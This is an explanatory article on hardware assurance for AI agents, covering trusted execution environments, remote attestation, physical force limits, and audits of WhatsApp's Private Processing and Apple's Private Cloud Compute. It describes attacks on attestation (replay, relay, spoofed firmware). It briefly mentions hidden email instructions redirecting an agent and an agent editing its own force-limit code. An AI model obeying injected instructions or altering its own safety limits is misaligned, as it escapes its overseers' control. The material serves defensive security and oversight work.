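# Hardware-based assurance for AI agents: trusted execution, attestation and physical limits

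## How hardware can vouch for a program or limit a machine

Hardware-based assurance uses physical components, rather than software alone, to give people grounds for trusting a computer system. For AI it takes two forms. In the first, a processor can isolate a program and sign a statement of which code it loaded, so that people can check it remotely. In the second, the machine around the AI can be built with physical limits, such as a motor too weak to crush a hand. The first form comes from cloud computing and the second from industrial safety engineering.

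AI agents need this assurance most. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) defines an agentic system as one in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks by planning, calling outside tools, reading and writing a lasting memory, and coordinating with other agents, with little or no human intervention between steps. The term AI agent also covers systems that move machinery. Because an agent often holds passwords and private documents and acts on them, it matters which program is really running and who can tamper with it.

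### What a user cannot see

Someone who uses an AI model over the internet sees only the text it returns, so they have to trust the seller about which model they are using. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the claims of "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without the makers' regional restrictions. They traced 17 such services through the code of 187 academic papers and tested 24 model offerings from three of them, comparing the answers with each model's "fingerprint". Eleven of the 24 failed the test, and three more differed considerably from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. These are grey-market sellers, so the failure rate does not apply to official providers. Zhang and colleagues treat a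 fingerprint as probabilistic evidence of a swap, not proof, but ordinary buyers had no better way to check.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a buyer could detect a swapped model by examining its outputs more closely, trying both the provider's tricks and the auditor's tests. The subtlest swap was a quantized copy, which is the same model with its numbers stored at lower precision so that it costs less to run. Classifiers trained to tell the original's text from the copy's scored around 50%, no better than chance. Asking the model its name fails too, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one. A statistical comparison of the two models' outputs also did no better than chance when the provider swapped only a fifth of the answers. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each word worked better, but the provider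 decides whether to reveal them. The provider's best trick is to identify the test questions and answer those with the genuine model, while using the cheaper one for everyone else. The experiments used models that are now old, but this trick does not depend on the model.

There is also a problem of privilege. An application runs on an operating system, which on a rented server usually runs on a hypervisor, the program that lets one physical machine host many virtual ones. Whoever controls a lower layer can ordinarily read and alter the memory of the layers above it. A rule inside an agent such as "never send a customer's file outside the company" therefore holds only if nobody with control of a lower layer interferes. Forough and colleagues give the example of a cloud operator with hypervisor access, who can read the model's weights and the user's conversation in plain text whatever protections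 the application has. Prompt filters, output classifiers and software sandboxes all run above the hypervisor, so adding more of them does not stop that operator. This is why there is interest in protections built into the chip.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Checking a machine has to start from something that is trusted without being checked, called the root of trust. In a processor, this is typically a secret key and a small amount of fixed circuitry and code, which the manufacturer vouches for by issuing a certificate. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, uses the term for components that need such an endorsement because they generate no evidence about themselves. The document, better known as RFC 9334, supplies the field's common vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical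 specifications, issued it as an informational document rather than a formal standard.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, builds on the root of trust. It is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that other software, including the operating system, cannot read or change what runs there. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group, defines it by three properties: some assurance of data integrity, of data confidentiality and of code integrity. A TEE can hold one sensitive piece of an application, as with Intel's SGX. It can also hold a whole virtual machine and protect it from the host that runs it, as with AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. This larger kind, called a confidential virtual machine, runs existing software without a rewrite but has far more code inside the TEE. In both kinds the processor encrypts what it writes to the memory chips, though this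 defence has known weaknesses against people with physical access to the machine. The slowdown can be modest. Cai and colleagues served a small language model with and without a TEE and found that the TEE reduced total throughput by about 3% under 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. A TEE is attractive because it removes the host's operating system and hypervisor from that base. The chip, its maker and the code inside the TEE remain, so the user has to trust the manufacturer instead of the provider. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes that cloud companies commonly put some of their own start-up code inside the customer's confidential virtual machine, which brings the provider back into the trusted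 computing base.

A TEE on a distant server is of little use to people who cannot check that it is there or what it runs. Checking this relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. For example, the widely used SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output, so a hash can identify one exact piece of code. A measurement is a hash of the code and configuration in a TEE. Remote attestation is a signed report of a measurement that lets a distant party check what the machine loaded and on what hardware.

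Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among three main roles. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* compares that evidence with known-good values and the manufacturer's endorsement, then issues a verdict. The *relying party* uses the verdict to decide, for instance, whether to release a medical record. The attester can carry the verdict and show it to whoever asks, like a passport. Alternatively, the relying party can forward the evidence to a verifier each time, as an employer orders a background check. One computer can also be both verifier and relying party, which is the simplest case to follow.

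### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a company rents a cloud server for an agent that sorts its customers' email. A customer's laptop must decide whether to send the mail to that server. The server is the attester, and the laptop is both verifier and relying party. The laptop already holds the chip maker's public certificate and the expected measurement, $M^*$, of a version of the agent that the customer is willing to trust.

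1. The laptop picks a long random number $n$ and sends it to the server.
2. The hardware hashes the components of the virtual machine, usually as it starts up: firmware $c_1$, operating system $c_2$, the agent's program $c_3$ and its configuration $c_4$. One common way is to chain the hashes. Begin with $m_0 = 0$ and compute $m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i))$ for each component in turn, where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means "followed by". The last value, $m_4$, is the measurement $M$.
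3. The chip signs a report that contains $M$, $n$ and a public key $k$, which the TEE has made for this connection.
4. The laptop makes three checks, the same ones that Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, sets out for a funding agency that scores proposals with AI. Does the signature trace back to the chip maker? Is the random number the one just sent? Does $M$ equal $M^*$?
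5. If all three pass, the laptop uses $k$ to encrypt the mail. Only the TEE holds the matching secret key.

Without the key in step 3, the operator could fetch a valid report from one machine while the laptop talked to another. ANSSI points out that proof that the hardware is genuine shows by itself only that some TEE produced a report.

Now suppose the operator edits one line of the agent's program so that it copies every message to a second address. This changes $H(c_3)$, which changes $m_3$ and then $m_4$. The chip is genuine and signs the new measurement, so the signature check passes, and the random number is correct. But the measurement doesn't match $M^*$, so the laptop sends nothing. The operator cannot substitute $M^*$ in the report, because that breaks the signature, and cannot send yesterday's report from before the edit, because it contains yesterday's random number. The random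 number ensures freshness, which means that the attestation was made for this request and not replayed from an earlier one.

| What happened on the server | Signature | Random number | Expected hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approved code runs unchanged | pass | pass | pass |
| The operator changes one line of the agent's program | pass | pass | fail |
| The operator replays yesterday's report | pass | fail | pass |
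| The operator writes the expected hash into the report | fail | pass | pass |
| The approved code has a dangerous flaw | pass | pass | pass |
| The approved code loads something harmful after the measurement | pass | pass | pass |

The bottom two rows are where most of the trouble lies.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash identifies code but doesn't show whether the code is any good. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a TEE "will faithfully execute whatever code it is given". In grant scoring, according to Bicakci, attestation can show that the agency used the declared model and rubric on the unaltered proposal, but an unfair rubric will still produce an unfair score.

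Someone therefore has to establish what code $M^*$ represents. If the agent's code is public, anyone can read it, build it and compute the hash. If it is proprietary, the customer can't tell what the hash represents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a solution in which an auditor inspects the secret code and ties the findings to its hash. The company can publish the hash without revealing the code, and customers can trace every attested output back to the audit. This seems workable, but the assurance is only as good as the auditor, and each new version of the agent has a new hash and needs a new audit.

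Measuring the code is an even weaker guarantee of how an agent will behave, because the same program with the same weights behaves differently depending on what it reads. An email with hidden instructions can redirect an agent without changing the measured code. Protecting one component also doesn't automatically protect the others. Forough and colleagues note that memory stores, tool interfaces and links between agents may lie outside the protected boundary even when the model runs inside it.

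Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, observe that in most current practice a machine's state is checked once, usually at start-up, and assumed to stay the same. A program can pass this check and load unauthorized code afterwards. The usual remedy is a chain in which each measured piece verifies the next before starting it. ANSSI judged in October 2025 that customers could not verify the whole chain on any of the confidential virtual machines that cloud providers then offered. Spina and colleagues propose to keep measuring at intervals while the program runs. The random number can't replace these repeated measurements, because it proves only that the chip signed the report after the laptop asked for it. The values in the report may date from much earlier, and the machine may change a moment later.

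All of this presupposes a particular opponent. A threat model is a statement of which attackers, with what access, a design is meant to resist, and ANSSI sorts the candidates into four:

- another customer on the same physical server;
- a malicious administrator of that server;
- someone with physical access to it;
- the manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain.

Hardware vendors explicitly exclude the last two. They have also only partly solved the problem of side channels, which are unintended routes, such as timing or power use, by which information leaks out. ANSSI is more critical than the vendors even about protection against the administrator, the attacker the technology was designed to stop. It advises turning on confidential virtual machines wherever they are available, as one more layer, but not relying on them against a hostile provider who mounts a targeted attack. No TEE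 can guarantee that a service keeps running, because the host can always shut it down.

### Limits on what a machine can do

A signed report has no effect until another device acts on it. For power grids, traffic control and hazardous chemical plants, Birkholz and colleagues describe making a device wired to the dangerous equipment the relying party, so that it accepts commands only from programs that pass attestation. This blocks unapproved programs, but an approved program can still issue a harmful command. Protection against that has to come from limits that do not depend on the program.

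In machine engineering, a sensor turns a physical quantity, such as heat or distance, into data. An actuator, such as a motor, valve or radiation beam, turns a command into physical action. A safety function, such as a monitored speed limit, is one whose failure would increase danger, so engineers build and test it to a stated reliability. An interlock physically prevents an action unless a condition is met, like the switch that stops a microwave oven when the door opens.

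Say an agent operates a heavy sliding door in a warehouse, and the owner wants the door never to press hard on a person. A limit on the door's force can go in three places.

A force limit can be placed in the main software, as a line in the agent's control program that stops the motor when the force reading gets too high. This costs almost nothing, and the owner can adjust it in an afternoon. However, the limit can also be changed by a bug, an intruder, or the agent itself if it has permission to edit its own files. Attestation helps somewhat, because it can confirm that the server loaded the version containing that line. But the line is still the only thing preventing the motor from using its full force.

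The limit can be placed in **a separate safety controller**, a second, much smaller computer with its own force sensor and a relay in the motor's power supply. If the force passes a threshold, the relay opens and the motor loses power, whatever the agent commands. The controller also runs software and can fail, but its program is short enough for people to test thoroughly. It can also allow more force when a sensor shows that nobody is near. The controller is useful only if it is independent of the agent's computer, and that independence is easily lost. If both computers read the same faulty sensor, or if the agent can reach the threshold setting over the network, they no longer provide separate limits. The designer also has to consider what happens after the relay opens, because a door that stops dead may leave someone pinned.

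An owner can limit a machine physically by fitting a motor too weak to injure anyone. A simple electric motor exerts its greatest torque, or twisting force, when something holds it still. That torque is $kV/R$, where $V$ is the supply voltage, $R$ is the resistance of the winding and $k$ is a constant of the motor. With 12 volts, 2 ohms and a $k$ of 0.05 newton-metres per ampere, the torque is 0.3 newton-metres. On a pulley of one centimetre radius, that produces a force of 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a three-kilogram bag. No command can increase this force; someone would have to change the motor, the supply or the pulley by hand.

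Even so, a physical limit covers only the quantity that it limits. The 30-newton limit applies to the motor's steady push, but a moving door also carries energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. Ignoring friction, this weak motor can bring a 100-kilogram door up to one metre per second in under two and a half metres of track. The door then carries 50 joules, compared with 2 joules at a fifth of that speed, and delivers that energy to whatever it hits. So the owner also needs a lighter door, a shorter track or a speed limit, and a speed limit probably means going back to a controller. Safety standards for industrial robots deal with force and speed together. The weak motor may also fail to open the door against a strong wind, which a software update can't fix.

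A single device can use attestation to limit a machine. Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware watchdog, a timer in a protected part of a computer that forces a restart unless it keeps receiving fresh attestation results. Malicious software that blocks updates therefore cannot keep control of the machine by doing nothing, because the watchdog will restart the machine. In the warehouse door example, the watchdog corresponds to the separate controller and attestation to its sensor.

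### Three terms and three questions

*Containment* means restricting an AI system to approved channels to the outside world, even if it tries to use others. A TEE keeps the host from looking in, but it does not itself restrict what the program inside may send out, so it does not provide containment. An operator who puts an agent in a confidential virtual machine may even find the agent harder to monitor.

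*Embeddedness risk* arises because an agent is a physical part of the world it acts on, so its actions may affect the processor that runs it, the sensors that inform it and the relay that limits it. The warehouse agent has no code for influencing the force sensor, but it controls a door that could knock the sensor out of place.

*Certification scope* is the product, version, uses and attackers that a certificate or safety assessment covers. A buyer who sees only the word "certified" may assume the certificate covers much more. ANSSI has certified several TEEs, but none of them offered secure remote execution, which is the ability to run code on a distant machine and attest it. In October 2025, the Common Criteria, the international scheme for such evaluations, had no profile for certifying that ability.

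Three questions apply to every system of this kind. The first is exactly what it guarantees, such as the identity of the code, the secrecy of the data or a limit on force. The second is whom the guarantee holds against, and whether that includes the operator, someone who can physically tamper with the hardware, or the agent itself. The third is what the people who checked the system left out, whether by choice, because of a contract or because they had no way to test it.

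## WhatsApp's Private Processing: attested AI and what an audit found

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end. Only the phones in a conversation hold the keys, so Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can't read the messages it carries. An AI model needs the plain text to summarise unread messages, and phones often lack the computing power to run such a model. An ordinary AI service would run the model on Meta's servers, which would give Meta access to the text that encryption is meant to protect.

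Private Processing is Meta's attempt to avoid this by running the model in TEEs. Meta (2025) announced it in April 2025 as an optional service in which nobody, including Meta and WhatsApp, can access the messages. Its first uses were summaries of unread messages and writing suggestions. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a Meta white paper last revised in October 2026, is the fullest description of the service. In it, Meta aims for the same level of privacy as end-to-end encryption but acknowledges that the service depends on different technology. Meta never has the key to end-to-end encrypted messages, whereas Private Processing handles readable text inside a machine in Meta's own data centre, so the user depends on the hardware and software to keep Meta out. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation,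 a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) start from the assumption that a conversation is private to its participants. They see adding AI as in conflict with that privacy, even when TEEs are used.

### One request, from phone to reply

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a group chat. In the current version of the system, the request goes as follows.

1. The phone obtains anonymous tokens from Meta, which show that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app but not whose app it is. It also fetches an encryption key from Fastly, a company that delivers web traffic for other firms.
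2. The phone asks for a connection through a relay server that Fastly runs. The relay removes the phone's internet address and passes the request to Meta, which checks the token and picks a machine.
3. A confidential virtual machine there creates a new pair of keys for this connection. The AMD processor signs an attestation report with the measurement, a hash of the new public key and a hash of some supporting evidence, which includes a random number from the phone.
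4. The phone checks the report. If any check fails, it closes the connection and sends no messages.
5. If every check passes, the phone encrypts the messages so that only the chosen TEE can decrypt them. A program in that TEE, the orchestrator, attests the other TEEs that run the AI models and passes the messages on to them. Those machines also have Nvidia graphics processors with protections of their own.
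6. The orchestrator encrypts the summary and returns it to the phone. It keeps no copy once the session ends.

Most of the checks in step 4 are ones the laptop made in the email example. The phone traces the signature to AMD's root key, which Meta builds into the app, and compares the random number and the public key. It also rejects processors whose security patches are too old.

The laptop held one expected hash, but Meta releases a new image of its virtual machine about once a week, so the phone accepts any measurement that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has recently signed to confirm that it is in a public log. Meta therefore can't run a special version of the software for one user without leaving a public record of its hash. An image expires after a few weeks, and Meta can withdraw one sooner through a revocation list that it reissues every three hours.

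This is weaker than a check against approved code, because Cloudflare signs only to confirm that it logged a hash and doesn't evaluate the code. If Meta logged a flawed or malicious version, phones would connect to it until somebody noticed. Researchers Meta considers eligible can obtain and inspect the program files, although Meta may withhold some, typically for up to 90 days, while a security fix is under embargo. The model's weights and standing instructions stay private. Users can turn on reports, off by default, that record what the phone sent and which attestations it accepted. The log is also a simple list that one company maintains, without the cryptographic structure that would let outsiders detect a deleted entry.

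Another exception sends text out of the TEE by design, because some features let the model search the web. The model writes a query from the user's prompt and the relevant conversation, and the TEE sends it unencrypted to Meta's servers, which forward it to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, does not link queries to the user's identity, and lets the user see them or turn searching off. Up to 500 characters per prompt, drawn from a private chat, can still reach Meta in readable form. The white paper is also inconsistent about prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a message redirect the model. It dismisses this risk in its threat table because it says these features share no data with anyone, but its pages on web search give prompt injection as a reason for the five-query limit.

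### Keeping an insider from choosing the victim

An engineer at Meta who broke into one of these machines could read a particular person's messages only if they were sent to that machine. The design is meant to prevent an attacker from steering them there, a property Meta calls non-targetability. It does this by separating what each company knows. Fastly knows the phone's address but cannot read the request. Meta can read enough of the request to route it, but it sees neither the address nor a token that identifies the user.

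Its effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose an insider controls $k$ of $N$ machines and each request goes to one at random. The chance that at least one of a person's $r$ requests reaches a compromised machine is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^r.$$

If an insider compromises one machine in 1,000, the chance that at least one of a target's 100 requests reaches it is a little under 10%. The insider would see messages from random users and would probably miss the intended victim. To improve the odds, the insider has to compromise more machines, which is harder to hide.

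Meta's software picks the machine partly by region, cluster and load, so the choice is not uniformly random. Someone who knows where the victim lives could concentrate on the machines that serve that region. For some features, the phone also connects directly to the chosen machine, which may show Meta the phone's address. For those features, Meta relies on random selection, a minimum number of candidate machines and strict limits on retries to stop anyone from repeatedly forcing new connections until the victim reaches the right machine.

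Two separate audits found a more basic weakness in an early version before launch. Meta's servers distributed the keys that phones used to encrypt requests for the relay, so Meta could have given one person a unique key and recognised that person's requests by it. Fastly now distributes the keys, so Meta cannot secretly do this. The arrangement still depends on Fastly and Meta not combining what they know. A contract forbids this, but the auditors did not review that contract.

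### What the auditors found

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for flaws in Private Processing before launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* that six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the audit in February 2025, with the full source code and access to running machines. They assumed that the attackers were Meta insiders with physical access to the servers. The final report is from August 2025. According to *Writing Help*, a German news article by heise, the report came out alongside the launch of WhatsApp's AI writing aid, together with a second audit that listed 21 issues. Meta had also commissioned the second audit, NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). In April 2026, Trail of Bits published its own account of the lessons, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

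Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could obtain messages during processing or that the service kept them afterwards. But they listed 28 issues, eight of high severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 and partly fixed four. It left the other eight unfixed, all of them low-severity or informational, and gave a reason for each. Four of the high-severity issues could easily recur in other TEE systems.

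One problem the audit found was that approved code could load something harmful after the measurement, as in the bottom row of the earlier table. WhatsApp's virtual machine read some settings from a file after it was measured, and an insider could have used those settings to make it run unapproved code. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of settings, each at most 50 characters long and without the special characters that such an attack needs.

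A related flaw involved the hardware tables that an operating system reads at start-up, which describe the machine's devices and how to use them. In a virtual machine, these tables come from the hypervisor, which a TEE is supposed to exclude. Since the measurement did not cover the tables, a malicious host could have described a false device and gained access to protected memory. Meta added a hash of the expected table to the measurement, along with a start-up program that rejects any other table. The hash of the agent's program does not cover inputs like these, so designers need to list everything that enters a TEE from outside and either measure it or treat it as hostile.

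AMD's firmware, the low-level software built into its processors, has had serious flaws, so a phone must check whether a server runs a repaired version. The WhatsApp app originally took the version number from the attestation report, which the firmware itself produces. Firmware that an attacker had already taken over could therefore report a newer version than the real one. AMD also issues a separate certificate for each chip and patch level, and old firmware cannot obtain the signing key for a newer level. The app now checks the version number in the report against the one in AMD's certificate.

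The last of the four was a lack of freshness. The server's report contained no random number from the phone, so anyone who compromised a TEE once, even in a laboratory, and stole its key could have reused the report indefinitely on an ordinary computer to access users' messages. Meta now includes the phone's random number from the current connection in every report.

Trail of Bits believes negative testing, or giving a system bad inputs to see whether it rejects them, would have revealed many of the issues. A test that only checks that a genuine server passes will miss all four flaws.

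Two high-severity issues remained partly open after the fixes. In one, the app accepted an attestation from any suitable AMD processor, whoever owned it. Signing keys from compromised AMD chips were freely available online, and AMD still issued valid certificates for them. Meta now publishes the identities of the processors it uses, so outsiders can look for known compromised ones. Meta considers this sufficient for now and plans to add stronger proof of a machine's identity later. Hess and colleagues disagreed that publishing the list gives full assurance, because outsiders still can't tell whether a listed processor is intact and in Meta's possession.

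The other was that nobody outside Meta could build the virtual machine image from public source code and get the same hash. Meta has moved parts of the system to open-source software, but reviewers still have to study the compiled program files, which is much slower than reading source code and makes a hidden backdoor harder to find.

The audit team did not attempt physical tampering, although its threat model included insiders with physical access. It did not examine the software of Fastly and Cloudflare, or the firmware and drivers of AMD and Nvidia. It also did not review log filtering or the isolation of applications inside the virtual machine, both of which Meta had only proposed at the time. These features are now part of the service, so the 2025 report does not cover all of the system as it runs today. Hess and colleagues recommended further reviews as the system matured.

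### Replay and relay

Trail of Bits attributed the flaws to implementation and deployment, not to the idea of a TEE. Other researchers found a weakness in the protocol that binds an attestation to a connection.

TLS is the standard protocol for encrypting internet connections. It starts with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on keys and the server proves its identity with a digital signature. *Attested TLS* adds an attestation report, so the client also learns what code the server runs. Meta's system puts the report inside the handshake.

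In a *replay*, an attacker presents an old report, which the client detects because the random number doesn't match. In a *relay*, the attacker obtains a new report from a genuine TEE while the client waits, and passes it on as its own. The signature is valid and the measurement and random number are correct, but the report describes a different machine from the one the client is talking to.

*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) had already warned that a compromised machine could claim a third system's properties as its own. It proposed tying the report to the server's public key, as Meta's design also does. An attacker who relays such a report lacks the matching secret key, so they cannot produce the signature that the handshake requires. This works as long as the secret key stays inside the TEE.

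Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven ways of tying a report to a TLS connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for any sequence of messages that would break a stated property. The property they wanted was

$$\forall\, e, x, y:\quad \text{Client}(e,x) \wedge \text{Server}(e,y) \rightarrow x = y.$$

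In words, if a client accepts evidence $e$ on a connection with secret $x$, and a server produced that evidence on a connection with secret $y$, then $x$ and $y$ must be equal. If they can differ, the evidence may have come from another connection. Sardar and colleagues checked this property for three secrets that TLS produces in turn. The last matters most because it encrypts the user's data.

| What the report is tied to | Shared secret from the first exchange | Key that encrypts the handshake | Key that encrypts the user's data |
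|---|---|---|---|
| Client's random number, server's public key, or both | fail | fail | fail |
| A value that both sides derive early in the handshake, alone or with the above | pass | fail | fail |
| The researchers' own proposal | pass | pass | fail |

They say the problem arises because the server produces the report before the client has authenticated the server, which ties the evidence to a party whose identity is unproven.

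If the report is tied only to the random number, an attacker just has to relay messages. If it also covers the server's public key, the attacker must first get the matching secret key. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, lists three ways to get it: physical access to the server, a side channel, or a transient execution attack, which exploits work that a processor does in advance and then discards. Sardar and colleagues add that the key may also be exposed if another party supplies it to the TEE or if the code has a bug. An attacker with only a network connection therefore cannot use the flaw against a system whose report covers the public key.

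The March 2026 CVE entry names only CoCoS, a confidential computing system for AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. It rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.5 out of 10, and the attack as complex. There was no patch at the time and no known exploitation. In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI accepted the finding and set out plans to change the system's design.

### What the finding means for Meta

*Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) lists Private Processing among the vulnerable systems and puts the CVE number beside it, but the CVE entry itself doesn't make the case against Meta's system. The paper treats Meta's reports as tied only to the client's random number. Meta's white paper, however, describes reports that cover both the random number and the server's public key, and Hess and colleagues found the public key in the reports even before Meta added the random number.

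If the white paper is accurate, the easy form of relay would fail against WhatsApp. The attacker would also need the secret key, and because Meta's servers create a new one for every connection, the attacker would have to steal it while the phone was waiting. That is much harder than reusing a key stolen months earlier, partly because of the audit's fix. But it doesn't rule out relay. CoCoS, too, ties its reports to a random number and a public key, and that combination failed the formal analysis. Participants in the standards work have also pointed out that signing a report during the handshake takes time, which an attacker could exploit.

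The partly fixed problem with processor identities also affects how hard relay is. If phones accept a report from any genuine AMD chip, an attacker can buy one and work on it in private. A stricter check that accepted only chips in Meta's data centres would make relay harder, even with the same protocol, because the attacker would have to compromise one of those chips without anyone noticing.

Meta does not appear to have replied publicly. Sardar's timeline includes acknowledgements from CoCoS and two other suppliers, Privasys and Edgeless Systems, but none from Meta. According to Cocos AI, the researchers included Private Processing in a presentation to a standards group in January 2026. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) named it again in July and included no comment from Meta. The October white paper does cover an attacker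 who steals a connection's secret key and tricks phones into connecting to a machine with no TEE. It relies on the random number to stop this attack, but describes that number as a defence against replay, and its threat table does not list relay.

In a talk in April, Sardar (2026) stressed that the vulnerability had survived an extensive audit by Trail of Bits. This is a fair warning about what audits can find, since a team reading code for a few weeks will seldom build a formal model of the protocol. But it is a little unfair to the auditors, because the random number they had asked for to stop replay does stop it. By April, Trail of Bits was also recommending a stronger measure, attestation over a value derived from the record of the whole handshake.

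### Repairing the protocol

The standard is still under discussion in SEAT, the Internet Engineering Task Force's working group on attestation and secure connections. One affected proposal was withdrawn on July 23, 2026, a day after the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group archived its own demonstration software, which was also vulnerable. Two other proposals combine a report during the handshake with further reports afterwards. Sardar considers both still vulnerable and argues for dropping the handshake report.

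Under that approach, the two computers first complete an ordinary TLS handshake. The server then produces a report tied to that connection before the client sends anything sensitive. Most services need to repeat attestation during a long session anyway, so Sardar sees no benefit in the added complexity of also doing it during the handshake. The argument seems strong, but while there are formal proofs that the other designs fail, Sardar only states a belief that this one protects the key for the user's data. The document is also one researcher's submission, and the task force has not endorsed it. The underlying paper passed peer review for ESORICS 2026, a security conference, and Sardar reports that several working group participants reproduced the results.

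Some companies object to the press coverage of the finding. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Anjuna accepts the research but denies that confidential computing is broken, arguing that one method of tying attestation to a connection needs replacing. Anjuna has an interest in this reading because it sells a product that it says already reflects the fix. The evidence still supports the reading, because the research concerns the link between an attestation report and a connection and does not show that the reports are false.

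A design from September 2026 attempts the repair without changes to existing TLS software. TLS 1.3 usually creates its keys by a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The client picks a secret $x$ and sends $g^x$, the server picks a secret $y$ and sends $Y = g^y$, and both can then compute $g^{xy}$, which an eavesdropper cannot. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties the report to the server's half of this exchange by including

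$$b = H(\text{Encode}(\text{server role}, \text{group}, Y)),$$

where the group is the mathematical setting that the two sides have agreed on. The client computes the same hash from the $Y$ that it received. If an attacker relays a report from another connection, the hashes differ. If the attacker also copies $Y$, it cannot compute $g^{xy}$ without $y$.

An attacker who steals the server's signing key then also needs the secret for that particular connection. The method still relies on the approved operating system and TLS software to keep $y$ inside the TEE. Anyone who extracts $y$ can derive the keys and read the user's messages, whatever the attestation report is tied to.

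## Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google servers and Nvidia chips

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, about a year before Meta announced a comparable service, WhatsApp's Private Processing. An iPhone runs small AI models itself and sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, whose servers are supposed to delete each request after answering it and give Apple's staff no way to see it. Meta had to build its system with other companies' processors, but Apple makes its own, and for two years the service ran entirely on Apple chips in Apple data centres. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia graphics processors. Apple's promises to users are the same, but keeping them now also depends on Google, Intel and Nvidia.

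### The 2024 design

In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the service, the company set five requirements:

- The servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards.
- Technical measures enforce the guarantees, so they do not rest on company policy.
- Nobody on the staff has privileged access to a running server, even during an outage.
- An attacker cannot single out one user without attempting to compromise the whole system.
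- Researchers can confirm that the servers run the same software that they inspected.

Each server had an Apple processor with a Secure Enclave, the separate security processor that also guards the keys in an iPhone. The server ran only code that Apple had signed and approved for that machine, and nobody could add code while it was running. At every restart, the server generated a new random encryption key for its disk and discarded the old one, so any data left on the disk became unreadable. Apple left out the remote shell that administrators normally use to log in to a server and type commands. It also replaced general logging with a fixed list of audited records.

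Hardware vendors usually exclude attackers with physical access from their threat models. Apple included them and defended against them partly through how it handled the servers. Staff took high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it and activating a tamper switch, then checked it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitored the process. To prevent attackers from targeting particular users, Apple used a third-party relay to hide the phone's IP address, as WhatsApp does. The phone also encrypted each request so that only some of the servers could read it. Apple's load balancer chose those servers without information identifying the user.

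### How the public log works

Before sending anything, the phone checks that the server's attested measurement matches a release in a public log. Unlike WhatsApp's log, Apple's has a cryptographic structure that exposes deletions.

The usual structure is a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes. Suppose the log holds four software releases, $r_1$ to $r_4$. The operator hashes each one to get $h_i = H(r_i)$, then combines the hashes in pairs:

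$$a = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad b = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad R = H(a \,\|\, b).$$

The operator signs and publishes the last value, the root $R$. To prove that $r_3$ is in the log, it only has to supply $h_4$ and $a$. The phone hashes $r_3$, combines the result with $h_4$ to get $b$, combines $b$ with $a$, and checks that the result is $R$. Even with a million releases in the log, a proof needs only 20 hashes. If the operator later alters or deletes $r_2$, then $h_2$, $a$ and $R$ all change, and anyone who kept the old root can tell. When the operator adds releases, another short proof shows that the new tree still contains the old one.

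This only works if people keep the roots and compare them. Otherwise the operator could show one log to researchers and another to a victim. Apple also gave itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, or less if an update came out sooner, so a harmful release could in principle handle requests from phones for weeks before any outsider could inspect it.

### What outsiders can inspect

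Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* opened the company's research tools to anyone with a Mac that has an Apple processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can use the tools to check the log for consistency, download a release, run it in a virtual machine with a demonstration model, and modify it to see what breaks. The virtual machine uses an imitation of the Secure Enclave and an adapted start-up process, so it tests the software much better than the chip. Apple publishes the program files for every production release but the source code for only some parts, such as those that produce attestations and filter logs. It offered up to $1 million for a remote attack that could run any code on a server, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that attestation did not cover.

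The tools have led to at least one serious finding. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, reports a flaw in the program that sets up a server as it starts. An attacker who could supply the server's configuration could write files with full privileges and redirect operational data, including data about AI requests, to an outside machine. Apple paid $150,000 for the report. Attestation could not have caught the flaw because it was in approved software, so its discovery through inspection is a decent argument for letting outsiders run the code.

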